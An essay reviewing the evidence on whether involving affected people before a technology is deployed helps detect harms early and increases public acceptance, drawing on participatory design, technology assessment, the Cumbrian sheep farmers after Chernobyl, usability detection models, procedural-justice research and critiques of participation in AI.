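# Involving affected people before a technology is deployed: the evidence on early detection of harm and on public acceptance

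## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Public participation in technology means letting people outside the firm or laboratory help design a technology, or judge its consequences, before it goes into use. Trade unions, parliaments, planning authorities and health services have organised it since the 1970s, and computing researchers now recommend it for artificial intelligence (AI). Some advocates defend it as a democratic right. Many also expect practical benefits, mainly that harms are found sooner and that people accept the technology more readily.

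*Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, June 2025) makes a practical case for participatory approaches, which it says "help anticipate and mitigate harms early and increase the acceptability of technologies". The paper belongs to a series that the Computing Research Association compiles every four years to inform policymakers. It cites no study for this claim and has no reference list. Its examples are systems that went wrong for lack of attention to the people concerned. The American health-insurance website HealthCare.gov confused many users at its launch in 2013, and police forces adopted facial recognition that often performs poorly on brown and Black faces. The paper argues that a human-centred approach could have found such faults before release. That may well be true, but the failure of a system built without participation is weak evidence that participation would have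 prevented it.

The idea is more than fifty years old. In the preface to the papers of a 1971 conference in Manchester, the design researcher Nigel Cross wrote that professional designers had failed to predict and "design-out" the adverse effects of their projects, and suggested citizen participation as a possible remedy. *Co-creation and the new landscapes of design* (Sanders and Stappers, 2008) reprints the passage. *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development* (Schot, 2001) names almost the same two benefits as the 2025 paper, fewer adverse effects and wider acceptability, and presents them explicitly as an assumption. *Nations at ease with radical knowledge* (Horst and Irwin, 2010) observes that academic studies of science and technology had often encouraged the belief that deliberation makes decisions better and more widely accepted.

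### Four links

The claim bundles together several things that can succeed or fail separately:

1. Detection: someone names a harm before deployment.
2. Uptake: the named harm leads to a change in the design, in the conditions of use or in the decision to deploy at all.
3. Fewer harms: the change works, and fewer people get hurt once the technology is in use.
4. Acceptance: people approve of the technology, tolerate it or use it, where they might otherwise have opposed it or sued.

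The share of harms averted is the product of the first three. In an invented example, participants name 80% of the harms that a technology would cause, 30% of the harms they name lead to a change, and half of the changes work. The share averted is then 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12%. The other 88% of the harms would still occur, though the exercise would look successful to an observer who saw only the first step. Perfect detection would raise the share averted only to 15%, while doubling uptake to 60% would raise it to 24%.

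Even the 12% overstates what participation contributed, because developers would have caught some of those harms on their own. Suppose that without participants they would have named 60% of the harms and handled them in the same way. They would then have averted 9%, so participation would have added three percentage points. Participation could add more if it also raised uptake, for instance because developers find it harder to set aside a complaint made in person.

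Each percentage being multiplied applies only to the harms that remain after the previous step, so multiplying a detection rate from one technology by an uptake rate from another does not give a meaningful total. Counting harms also gives a confusing menu the same weight as a wrongful arrest. A more careful version would weight each harm by its severity and subtract any new harm the changes caused.

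A rise in acceptance does not show that harm fell, because acceptance is people's attitude to a technology. Acceptance might rise because the technology became safer, or because people liked being asked, even if nothing changed as a result. It might fall if involving them publicises a danger that few had noticed.

### Why "early" matters

Acting early is a response to a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This problem is called Collingridge's dilemma, or the dilemma of control.

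Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. By the time these effects were clear, change was hard. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, attributes this difficulty to technologies coming to depend on each other, so that changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds the political explanation that groups with an interest in keeping the technology gather around it and obstruct control.

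According to Collingridge, people can avoid a technology's undesired consequences only if they know that it has or will have harmful effects and are able to change it to avoid them. These conditions correspond closely to detection and uptake, and the dilemma is that they seldom hold at the same time. Early participation is meant to identify harmful effects while the technology can still be changed. It depends on affected people knowing something at that stage that developers do not.

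Collingridge had little faith in better foresight. He argued that because mistakes are inevitable, decision-makers should prefer options whose errors can be detected quickly and corrected at low cost. Croy objects that following this advice also requires foresight. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, so nobody could have said which line of development would be cheapest to correct. In Croy's view, most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance of their effects and knowledge that comes too late. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. The case for early participation depends on Croy being right about at least some technologies, because consulting people early is useful only if there is a period when effects are partly foreseeable and designs are still partly open.

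Not knowing a technology's effects in advance also makes it hard to choose whom to ask. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to determine beforehand which parties a technology will affect. A meeting about the car in 1908 might have included drivers, coachmen and perhaps people who lived on busy streets, but probably nobody to represent the children who later breathed leaded exhaust.

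### Where the evidence comes from

Participation has several separate histories, and their founders wanted different things from it.

Participatory design, or co-design, means designing a technology together with the people who will use it or be affected by it. The Scandinavian tradition began in the early 1970s, when computer professionals in Norway, among them Kristen Nygaard, worked with the Iron and Metalworkers Union to give its members more influence over the computer systems entering their workplaces. Kuhn and Winograd (1996) recount in *Participatory Design* that Nygaard and the union also helped to create a national agreement that gave unions rights in decisions about the design and deployment of new workplace technology. Bauhaus Dessau dates the Norwegian project to 1971–73 and its Swedish successor, DEMOS, to 1975–79. In DEMOS, researchers worked with union members at sites including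 a locomotive repair shop and a daily newspaper. In UTOPIA, which started in 1980, Swedish and Danish researchers and a graphic workers' union designed tools for laying out newspaper pages. Interviews had given the designers a poor grasp of skills that the workers used but did not put into words, so the team turned to cheap mock-ups and role play.

Participatory technology assessment (pTA) is organised deliberation by lay citizens or stakeholders on the consequences of a technology, intended to inform decisions about it. It developed around parliaments. Technology assessment had begun as expert advice, and the US Congress maintained an Office of Technology Assessment to provide it from 1972 to 1995. *Making the invisible visible* (Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden, 2019) links the turn towards participation to the feminist, environmental, antinuclear and patients' movements, which demanded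 that citizens have a say in decisions that affected them.

The best-known format is the consensus conference, which Denmark's Board of Technology, set up in 1986, first held in 1987. Richard Sclove's 2010 essay *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the procedure. The board recruited about 15 laypeople who roughly reflected the Danish population. They read about and discussed the subject in a planned programme, questioned experts and stakeholders at a public forum, deliberated, and presented their recommendations, which were only advisory, at a press conference in the parliament building. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, lists more than 20 such conferences between 1987 and 2011. Denmark abolished the public board in 2012, and a foundation took over its work, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*.

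Constructive technology assessment (CTA) came from the Netherlands, where a 1984 government memorandum led to a new assessment organisation, NOTA, in 1986. CTA's proponents thought that both expert and participatory assessment arrived too late. According to Schot, people use those methods to judge options already designed, and mainly to shape public policy. CTA is meant to change the design process by bringing technology developers together with users, citizens, workers and regulators from the start and through every redesign. After an evaluation in 1992, NOTA moved away from CTA and, renamed the Rathenau Institute, concentrated on informing parliament and on public debate.

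Health services took up co-design later. One widely used method, experience-based co-design, starts with a film in which patients talk about their care. Patients and staff watch and discuss it, agree on priorities, and then work in small groups on prototype solutions. *Experience-based co-design*, an article on adapting the method to several sites, dates the method's first reported use to 2007 and cites a 2014 review that found more than 59 projects in six countries. Participants often design a service, such as how a clinic is run, and only sometimes a device or software.

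Participatory AI applies these older ideas to AI systems. Mihalcea and colleagues urge AI developers to learn from research fields that have long included people in designing and evaluating technology. They also want the work to begin with the problem, so that a group may conclude that the solution should not involve AI.

"Early" participation can take place at very different stages before deployment, and the stage affects which kinds of uptake are possible. A UTOPIA designer could still change the tool itself. A Danish lay panel often met after companies had already developed a technology, when the remaining question was how the state should regulate it.

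### Who takes part, and with how much say

Affected people are those who will bear a technology's consequences, whether or not they use it. In one of the 2025 paper's examples, child-welfare agencies use algorithms to help decide where to place children and to identify risks. Caseworkers use the software, but foster children and families may never see it, although it can determine where a child lives. A developer who tests the system thoroughly with caseworkers will learn whether it suits their work but may learn little about how it affects the children.

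Methods differ in how far they reach beyond users. Sanders and Stappers describe business approaches that work only with "lead users", people who have already found inventive ways to do things, and doubt that such a select group can speak for the majority. At the other extreme, a consensus conference uses a panel that resembles the general population, so it may include nobody whom the technology would affect especially badly.

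Participants also differ in how much they can decide. NHS England's *co production* page describes a scale from informing people about a proposal, through consultation, engagement and co-design, to co-production, which is an equal partnership from start to finish. In consultation, the organisers ask for opinions but make the decision themselves, whereas in shared decision-making the participants can determine at least part of the outcome. Power delegation is the extent to which participants can determine the outcome.

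Labels are a poor guide to how much power participants have. NHS England reserves equal partnership for co-production, whereas *Potentials and challenges of using co-design in health services research* attributes an equal level of power to participants in co-design. Kuhn and Winograd report four more useful criteria, which Tom Erickson of Apple proposed in 1994: how directly participants deal with the designers, how long they stay involved, how much of the system they may discuss, and how much control they have over design decisions. The early Scandinavian projects scored high on all four, and labour agreements secured participants' control over decisions. Much of the later work borrowed these projects' mock-ups and workshops without such agreements.

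Researchers who study acceptance use four more terms. Suppose a hospital is considering software that would set nurses' shifts. The nurses have voice if they can state their views before the managers decide. They have only pseudo-voice if the managers hold a meeting but will not consider what the nurses say. Perceived procedural fairness is how fair the nurses think the decision process was. Outcome favourability is how closely the decision matches what a nurse wanted beforehand. A nurse who wanted the software may be content with a decision to adopt it even if nobody consulted her, so a study of voice has to separate the effect of being heard from the effect of getting one's way.

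### Acceptance and acceptability

Acceptance is what people think of a technology or a decision and what they do about it. Acceptability is a judgement about whether the technology deserves acceptance, given its effects and how people decided on it. A technology can have one without the other. Customers may happily use a product that is slowly injuring them, and residents may fight a safe installation for years.

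The difference matters for the 2025 sentence, which says "acceptability". If that means the technology deserves more acceptance, this half of the claim follows almost automatically once harms have fallen and the process has been fair. If it means more people will approve or fewer will object, it is a separate prediction that surveys, usage figures and court records can disprove.

Organisers have not always distinguished detecting harm early from gaining public acceptance. Lucivero and colleagues complain that technology assessment often discusses whether stakeholders will accept a technology but neglects whether it is desirable. Horst and Irwin found that policy documents tend to treat public unease as an obstacle and to recommend deliberation as the way to remove it. An organiser with that aim could count a meeting as a success when opposition faded, even if the objections were sound.

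Some advocates support participation for reasons other than detecting harm early or gaining public acceptance. Horst and Irwin cite the sociologist Brian Wynne, who holds that the purpose of early public engagement is to challenge the social and cultural assumptions built into scientific knowledge. He emphatically rejects treating it as a way to predict and manage impacts. Arguments of this kind, like the argument that people have a democratic right to participate, would still hold even if participation were found to prevent few harms and win few people over.

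## The case for involving affected people early

In a 1990 article, Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, divided the arguments for public participation into three types, and environmental researchers still use his labels. *Why Should the Public Participate in Environmental Decision-Making?* (Kiss, 2014) restates them. The substantive argument is that lay people judge risk as soundly as experts do, and sometimes more soundly, because they see problems and solutions that experts miss. The instrumental argument is that participation makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results. The normative argument is that leaving such decisions to technical experts is incompatible with democratic ideals.

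Many advocates make all three arguments at once. Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues point out in *Rationales for public participation in environmental policy and governance* that the arguments can conflict, because each implies inviting different people.

| Reason for participation | Whom to include | When to include them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substantive | People with additional knowledge | When they can improve the content of the decision |
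| Instrumental | People who could block the decision, or whom the organisers need to carry it out | When it makes implementation smoother |
| Normative | Everyone with a stake | At every stage and on every issue |

In the earlier example of a hospital considering software to set nurses' shifts, a manager who involves nurses for substantive reasons would look for those who know how colleagues swap shifts in practice when a child falls ill. A manager who does so for instrumental reasons would start with the union. On normative grounds, every nurse should have a say, including those with nothing new to report and no power to obstruct the software.

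Wesselink and colleagues interviewed 43 environmental professionals in 11 European countries and found that instrumental reasons for participation dominated, along with a fourth kind they call legalistic, where people organise participation because the law requires it. An organiser with purely instrumental reasons treats the goal as fixed and opens only the details to discussion. Such an organiser is not looking for harms, though they may still hear about one.

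### What affected people know

The substantive argument rests only on the premises that a technology's effects depend partly on the conditions in which people use it, and that the people who live and work in those conditions know things about them that designers do not. Lay people do not have to be good at science for the argument to hold.

The best-known case involves sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl accident. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the accident onto the hills of northern and western Britain. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, including Cumbria, and said the ban would last three weeks. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* describes what followed, drawing on long interviews with Cumbrian hill farmers.

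The official forecast was reasonable given its assumptions. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains that the caesium in a lamb's body falls by about half every 12 days. Early samples of Cumbrian lamb had measured 1,500 becquerels per kilogram against a limit of 1,000, so a lamb at that level would pass the test after about a week on clean grass. But the grass stayed contaminated. Scientists had studied caesium in clay soils, which bind it so that plants cannot take it up. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. According to Nisbet, the restrictions initially covered about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep, a fifth of the British flock, and the last ended only in 2012.

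The farmers had not foreseen the mistake about the soil. Some later retellings credit them with more than Wynne reports. In *The Physicist and the Shepherd*, for example, Waldman writes that the farmers predicted years of contamination while the physicists predicted three weeks. In Wynne's account, ecologists may have known about the mistake, and some told the interviewers afterwards that they had warned the government and that officials had ignored them.

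The farmers did know how hill farming works, and they caught errors about it that the scientists had missed. Officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures so that their caesium levels would fall. But valley grass is scarce in the Lake District, and one farmer said that extra grazing would reduce it to "a desert in days", with damage that would carry over into the next year's breeding. Scientists also spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on hillside plots and fenced sheep in to test whether it worked. The farmers told them that sheep used to open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

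The bentonite trial is good evidence because the farmers gave their warning in advance and about something anyone could check. We cannot tell from it how often such warnings are right, because Wynne does not count the farmers' mistaken objections as well as their sound ones. Many of the farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex on the nearby coast, and one pointed out that the hot spots lay where steam from its cooling towers hit the hills. Officials insisted that the source was Chernobyl. They later conceded that only about half of the caesium came from there and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield, so neither side had been entirely right.

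The same pattern appeared during the 2001 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, again in Cumbria, when officials searched by helicopter for half a million sheep that did not exist, according to a local interviewee quoted in *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic*. It was May, and they were using a count from a June two years earlier, when there would have been many more animals on the hills. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* notes that local knowledge has repeatedly proved more sensitive to local realities than expert accounts, but that this literature consists mostly of case studies. Researchers chose these cases to study public discontent with experts, and places where the experts were right and nobody complained would attract less attention. The cases therefore show that local people sometimes know things that experts miss,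 but not how often this happens.

The sheep farmers were reacting to an emergency, whereas the claim about early participation concerns technologies that nobody has yet introduced. A later consultation comes closer, because people named the drawbacks of measures before anyone adopted them. In 1997, with restrictions still in force, radiation scientists took a list of possible alternatives to farmers, their unions, park authorities and others. The options included improving the upland pasture, bringing in clean feed, and giving sheep slow-release capsules of Prussian blue, a compound that reduces the caesium they absorb. Nisbet reports that farmers or other participants rejected many of the options, some because they could harm a sensitive landscape and some because they would damage the image of upland lamb as an "organic product". Because the rejected measures did not go ahead, nobody can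 say whether the feared damage would have occurred.

### Bringing people in at the design stage

The farmers encountered the scientists' plans only once they were in operation. Schot argues for involving people from the design stage, as constructive technology assessment does, and his reasons go beyond collecting local facts. He writes that developers tend to optimise a technology first, then check whether users accept it, and finally see whether it fits the regulations. By then, they ask users only narrow questions. Car makers, for example, invite drivers to try the latest model and fill in a questionnaire about comfort, speed and acceleration. They learn that drivers want more of all three, but they don't ask what is wrong with how the drivers get around.

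Schot expects more from negotiation than from questionnaires. People who have to agree on a design must explain their assumptions about its use, and others can then dispute them. An engineer may not realise that a design requires two free hands until someone who usually carries a child objects. This requires designers and affected people to meet. In 1995 residents of Groningen in the Netherlands held four intensive workshops on the city's traffic congestion and came up with several workable schemes, but the traffic engineers were absent, which in Schot's view defeated the main purpose.

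His most successful example is a Dutch project on protein foods to replace meat. Companies, universities, supermarkets, and consumer and environmental organisations met three times, and the meetings revealed that the developers had paid too little attention to taste and texture. The project shows that outsiders can redirect research at an early stage, but it is weaker evidence about detecting harm, because a bland meat substitute mostly hurts its manufacturer.

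Because technologies develop in unpredictable ways, Schot does not expect one meeting to reveal every consequence. He wants people to repeat the exercise throughout design and use, and designers to leave choices open for as long as they can. He cites a waste disposal site whose builders designed it so that they could alter it later to reduce risk. This partly answers Collingridge's doubts about foresight, since a group that misses a danger at the first meeting may notice it at a later one, while designers can still change the technology.

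### The arithmetic of noticing

Usability researchers, who study how easily people can operate a system, have a simple model of how many faults a group will find. If one person notices a particular problem with probability p, that person misses it with probability 1 − p. If n people look independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them notices is therefore

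1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this curve to data from 11 interfaces and found a good fit. Researchers had watched users attempt tasks on five of the interfaces, and evaluators had inspected the other six against established principles. The probability that one more person would find an average problem ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, with a mean of 0.31. At that mean, five people would find about 84% of the problems.

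The same arithmetic gives the substantive argument a precise form. Take an invented harm that each developer has a 1% chance of noticing and each affected person a 20% chance. Ten developers find it with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. When three affected people join them, the probability becomes

1 − (0.99¹⁰ × 0.8³) ≈ 0.54,

or 54%. Three extra developers would have raised it only to 12%. A team made up solely of developers would need 77 members to do as well as the mixed group of 13.

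The gain comes entirely from the difference between 1% and 20%. When affected people cannot perceive a hazard, their p is zero, and adding any number of them leaves the probability at 10%. Caesium in grass has no colour or smell. A worker breathing a dust that causes cancer 30 years later feels nothing unusual. A loan applicant turned down by biased software sees one refusal, but the bias is visible only across thousands of decisions. For such hazards, it is more useful to add a different kind of expert. One toxicologist with a 30% chance of recognising the danger would raise the ten developers' figure from 10% to 37%. Cumbria needed both farmers to predict what would happen to fenced sheep and soil ecologists to predict what would happen to caesium in peat, because neither group had the other's expertise.

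The formula also gives no general reason to prefer lay people. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, three separate groups inspected a telephone banking system. The probability that an inspector would find an average problem was 0.21 for people without specialist training, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for people who knew both usability and that kind of interface. At those rates, three untrained inspectors would find about half of the problems, and three inspectors with both kinds of expertise would find 93%. Studies that compare lists of harms from different groups can test whether affected people have the higher p for the harms that matter.

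The model also makes the generous assumption that people notice problems independently, when three nurses from the same ward will tend to notice the same ones. In the extreme case, where they all notice exactly the same problems, the three count as one person, and the 54% in the example falls to 28%. Recruiting people in different situations is therefore usually better than recruiting more people in the same one.

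An average chance of detection can also overstate how many harms a group will find. If affected people each have a 40% chance of noticing any given harm in one half of a technology's harms, and no chance of noticing those in the other half, their average p is 0.2, as before. Three of them, working without developers, would find 39% of the harms, compared with 49% if every harm were equally easy to notice. Adding more people could never raise the share above half. If later participants repeated what earlier ones had said, an organiser might conclude that the list was nearly complete when half the harms were still missing.

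Timing also matters. People in the usability studies mostly had something to try. Nielsen had earlier shown that evaluators found it much harder to notice missing features in a paper mock-up than in a running prototype. If showing people a sketch instead of a working system cut their p from 0.2 to 0.05, three affected people would raise the developers' 10% only to 22%. This is a small-scale version of Collingridge's dilemma, because changes are easiest to make when people have the least to react to. The UTOPIA project used mock-ups and role play to let graphic workers go through the motions of their job with equipment that did not yet exist, which was one way of raising p early.

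Lastly, a problem counts as found only if the people running the test or meeting learn of it. In a usability test, the user has to run into the difficulty and the experimenter has to recognise it. In a meeting, someone who has noticed a problem must also be willing to mention it. The Cumbrian farmers hardly ever voiced their suspicions of Sellafield in public, partly because relatives and neighbours worked there. An outsider who relied on public meetings would have thought them much less worried than they were.

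### Being heard and accepting the outcome

The instrumental argument is that consulting people makes them more likely to accept a decision. In the simplest version, people object less to a decision they helped make because it is closer to what they wanted. Psychologists have defended a more surprising version, in which having a say makes people more willing to accept even a decision that goes against them, and have offered two main explanations for it.

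John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a lawyer, developed their account of why people value having a voice in decisions from experiments on legal disputes in the 1970s. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, which is control over the evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. People in a bitter dispute will often hand the decision to a judge, since neither side trusts the other to make it. They are much less willing to give up control over the process, because presenting their own case is their remaining means of getting a fair result. In the experiments, participants tended to think a procedure fairer when each side presented its own case than when a court-appointed investigator presented both, whether they won or lost. On this account, people value a voice because it might influence the outcome, so they should see no value in a hearing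 that could not change anything.

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler gave a different account in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). They argued that people care about their standing in the groups they belong to, and judge it partly by how authorities treat them. An official who listens carefully to a resident shows her that she counts as a full member of the community, whatever the official then decides. If Lind and Tyler are right, being heard matters to people even when it doesn't change the decision, and it can make that decision seem fairer. A hearing could also do damage if people conclude that the official is only pretending to listen.

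The two accounts give different predictions about people who speak after the decision. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in an experiment published in 1990 as *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. Students were to work towards a target on a task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and some not at all. Those who spoke afterwards rated the procedure fairer than those who never spoke, which should not have happened if people valued voice only as a means of influence. Those who spoke beforehand rated it fairer still. The students' sense of control explained only part of the effect of voice, so the experiment supports both accounts, in that people want influence as well as a hearing.

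This result implies that an authority can gain something by listening even when it has little room to change its plans. But a company could then get part of the benefit of participation by holding meetings and ignoring what people said in them, so a rise in perceived fairness would not show that anyone had acted on a warning. The students who spoke too late to have any influence had only pseudo-voice by the definition used here, but they may have minded it less because nobody misled them about the timing.

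The laboratory experiment also differs greatly from a real decision about a waste incinerator. The students had little to lose and dealt with one experimenter on one occasion, and the main result concerned how fair they thought the procedure was. Applying that result to the acceptance of technology assumes that a sense of fairness survives high stakes and organised opposition, and that it affects what people do. Researchers have since run experiments on technology decisions. The National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation* reports one in which people supported a NASA plan more when told that the public had helped to shape it.

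Some older evidence from real disputes suggests that influence matters a good deal when people feel threatened. *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (Fiorino, 1989) reviews surveys about where to put hazardous waste facilities. In five Massachusetts towns, offers of compensation had almost no effect on residents' willingness to accept a facility. The proposal that changed attitudes most would have let local officials and citizens carry out regular safety inspections. Another study found that a community safety board with substantial authority helped win acceptance. These proposals offered residents power over a danger, which is much more than a chance to comment. The results fit Thibaut and Walker's emphasis on control, but people may also have thought, sensibly, that a site they could inspect would be safer.

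The Cumbrian farmers' experience is closer to Lind and Tyler's account. Wynne found that the scientists lost credibility both by making mistakes and by not admitting them, and that the farmers took the neglect of their expertise as an attack on who they were. Relations improved when monitoring teams began to work alongside the farmers, who helped measure the radioactivity in their own sheep and discussed the readings. Nisbet judged that this restored their dignity. For two decades, when scientists proposed alternatives to the burdensome testing scheme, those involved mostly preferred to keep it. Respect is unlikely to be the only reason, since the tests also reassured customers that the lamb was safe to eat. Farmers came to trust local officials and the scientists who visited them, but they never stopped mistrusting central government.

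### A say as something people deserve

The normative argument starts from the view that highly technical policy decisions need not be exceptions to democratic practice (Laird 1993). Fiorino quotes Harvey Brooks, a scholar of science policy, who valued lay participation partly because it sustains acceptance and partly as "an intrinsic political value".

Philosophers have justified this view in several ways. According to Kiss's summary, Jürgen Habermas holds that a decision is legitimate only if everyone it affects could accept it after a discussion free from domination. They must all have the same chance to raise questions, challenge claims and say what they feel and want. Habermas acknowledged that no real discussion meets these conditions and proposed them as a standard for judging real ones. A more everyday argument is that it is wrong to impose a serious risk on people without hearing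 them. This argument applies to private companies as well as governments, which matters because companies design most technology and are not elected.

Evidence about the effects of consultation cannot refute an argument of this kind, because the argument does not depend on those effects. Suppose a government chose at random which towns to consult about a new chemical plant, and ten years later the consulted towns had just as many illnesses and lawsuits as the others. This result would seriously weaken the substantive and instrumental arguments, but it would not settle whether residents of the other towns had a right to a hearing. Similarly, surgeons would still need patients' consent even if patients recovered equally well without being asked.

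Evidence can still show that a particular procedure falls short of the standard set by the normative argument. Fiorino describes a water-planning programme in North Carolina that used 17 methods of participation, from newsletters to workshops on goals. More than half of those who took part represented organised interest groups, and participants were on average better off than the population. If all affected people deserve a say, the programme failed in that respect, however good the resulting plan. When Dutch planners consulted the public on expanding Rotterdam's harbour in the 1990s, 71% of the participants surveyed said that citizens had little influence on the outcome, which counts against that consultation on the same grounds.

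Some democratic arguments for participation make predictions that can be tested. Kiss notes that Rousseau and John Stuart Mill valued participation because it teaches citizens to consider interests other than their own. If people left public meetings as self-interested as they arrived, this argument would fail, but that finding would not refute the claim that they had a right to attend.

Those who reject the normative argument therefore have to answer it with moral and political reasons. One is that citizens already have a say through the parliaments they elect. A reply is that a vote every few years gives them hardly any influence over the thousands of technical choices that officials and companies make in between. Another objection is that consultation takes time, and delay can harm people with claims of their own, such as patients waiting for a new treatment. A third is that some of those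 affected cannot take part. Kiss reports that environmental critics of Habermas raise this objection on behalf of future generations and animals, which may have the most at stake in a decision. A right to a say does nothing to protect those who cannot use it, and might even leave them worse off if the participants agreed to shift the burdens onto them.

The normative argument also supports involving people early. People who first hear of a technology after the factory is built can approve of it or regret it, but they have no real part in deciding whether to build it. If they have a right to influence the decision, they have a right to be heard while it is still open. Norway's national agreement on workplace technology gave unions something like this right, which they could use without first proving that their advice would make the machines safer.

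## The case that participation achieves less than is claimed

People may have a right to be heard whatever the outcome, but the substantive and instrumental arguments for participation depend on predictions that could be wrong. Sceptics doubt that lay people can foresee the harms of a new technology, that anyone acts on what they say, that the benefits reach people who did not take part, and that a fair procedure leads people to accept a decision they dislike.

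### Foreseeing what does not yet exist

Nobody can know a technology from experience, as a hill farmer knows sheep, while it is still an idea in a laboratory. Sceptics say that people asked about it then must take their opinions from the experts who brief them, the newspapers, the last technology that caused a scandal, or some other source, so the organisers collect hopes and fears that experts and journalists had already expressed. According to *Open Engagement*, many scientists do not accept that people without scientific expertise should take part in decisions about scientific matters.

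Joyce Tait, who studies the governance of science, warned in an article excerpted by the Innogen Centre (2010) that decisions would vary as public opinion reacted to the latest events, with media campaigns amplifying the swings. She wanted rules of engagement that set standards for the evidence participants bring. Newig (2007), in *Does public participation in environmental decisions lead to improved environmental quality?*, reports the objection that authorities usually have more reliable ways of gathering information, especially on technical questions. Discussion may not help either, because groups that seek consensus can drift towards riskier decisions and stop listening to criticism.

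One reply is that participation should not be judged by how well it predicts a technology's effects. In *See-through Science*, Wilsdon and Willis want the public to scrutinise the assumptions, values and visions that drive science, and to do so while research is still at an early stage. People can ask who wants a technology and why without predicting its effects. But a panel that asks good questions about a technology's purpose may still miss how it could harm people.

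A better reply, at least on detection, is that people already know the setting in which a new technology will be used. The bentonite trial was also new, but the Cumbrian farmers could spot problems with it because they knew their sheep.

Researchers could test this by giving two similar panels different briefings on the same technology. If each panel listed the harms its briefing described, that would strongly support the sceptics. If both panels named harms that appeared in neither the briefings nor the press, and some of those harms later occurred, the participants probably contributed knowledge of their own.

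### Participation that comes too late

Other critics think participation is futile because organisers invite the public only after someone has chosen what to build and why. In their view, participants can adjust the details, and their presence makes the decision look more democratic than it was. The critics call this participation-washing. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to efforts that misuse the label of participation, are carried out weakly, or exploit participants' voices for aims chosen in advance.

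Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) argue in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that much participation in machine learning is unpaid work, as when people improve a product by using it, often without knowing. Consultations tend to be short, with no lasting commitment from the designers. Where cities require a workshop before granting a permit, it can become a performance whose results the experts ignore. Sloane and colleagues prefer long partnerships based on mutual benefit, but doubt that companies can easily sustain them.

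They also point to a conflict between participation and the business model of software companies. A consultation draws on knowledge of one place, while a software company profits by selling the same product in many places without a matching rise in costs. What residents of one city said may not apply in the next, and holding another consultation there costs money.

The complaint is much older than AI. Birhane and colleagues, who favour participation, point to British colonial rule in the 1920s, which worked through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from their involvement. They also quote Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that participation without redistributing power lets the powerful claim to have considered all sides while only some benefit. Arnstein described participation as a ladder, with managing dissent at the bottom and citizen control at the top. *The urban right to AI* (2026)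 places many AI initiatives, including user surveys and one-off consultations, on the "tokenistic" rungs in the middle.

Public participation in biotechnology attracts the same criticism. *Building public trust and acceptance towards spray-on RNAi biopesticides* examines gene-silencing techniques that regulators treat as genetic modification. The public joins late, comments on risk assessments that experts have defined, and has little influence. The campaign group Corporate Watch doubts that involving people earlier would help, because wider power relations would still keep the results from shaping the technology.

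Evidence from industry partly supports the critics. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, reviewed guidance from 29 organisations, 22 of which expected involvement to help anticipate risks. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners about their own practice. The most common ways of involving outsiders were testing prototypes (42%) and testing usability (41%), which usually happen after the system's purpose is set. None of the ten practitioners they interviewed had worked out that purpose with intended users or affected non-users. Most survey respondents came from a paid online panel, so the percentages are a rough guide to the industry.

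Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, try to explain why participation still falls short despite years of criticism. They read 22 documents on three American public systems, including a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County. In their account, officials record participation in forms they can count and audit, such as meetings held and comments received. A demand not to deploy the system at all does not fit these forms, so officials leave it out or record it as one preference among others.

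Pandey and Saxena's clearest case is Detroit, where the police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or council approval. At a council hearing in 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty said the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councillor defended his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the city renewed the contract. Pandey and Saxena conclude that the council had treated a criticism of racial surveillance as merely a preference that other preferences could outweigh. They may be right, but victims of crime are affected people too, and a council can sincerely consider an objection and still reject it.

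Defenders of participation can reply that bad timing is a choice. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and found participation most often in formulating the problem (85 projects) and seldom in training the model (16) or developing it (9). Because the catalogue included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, these figures show that early participation happens, but not how common it is.

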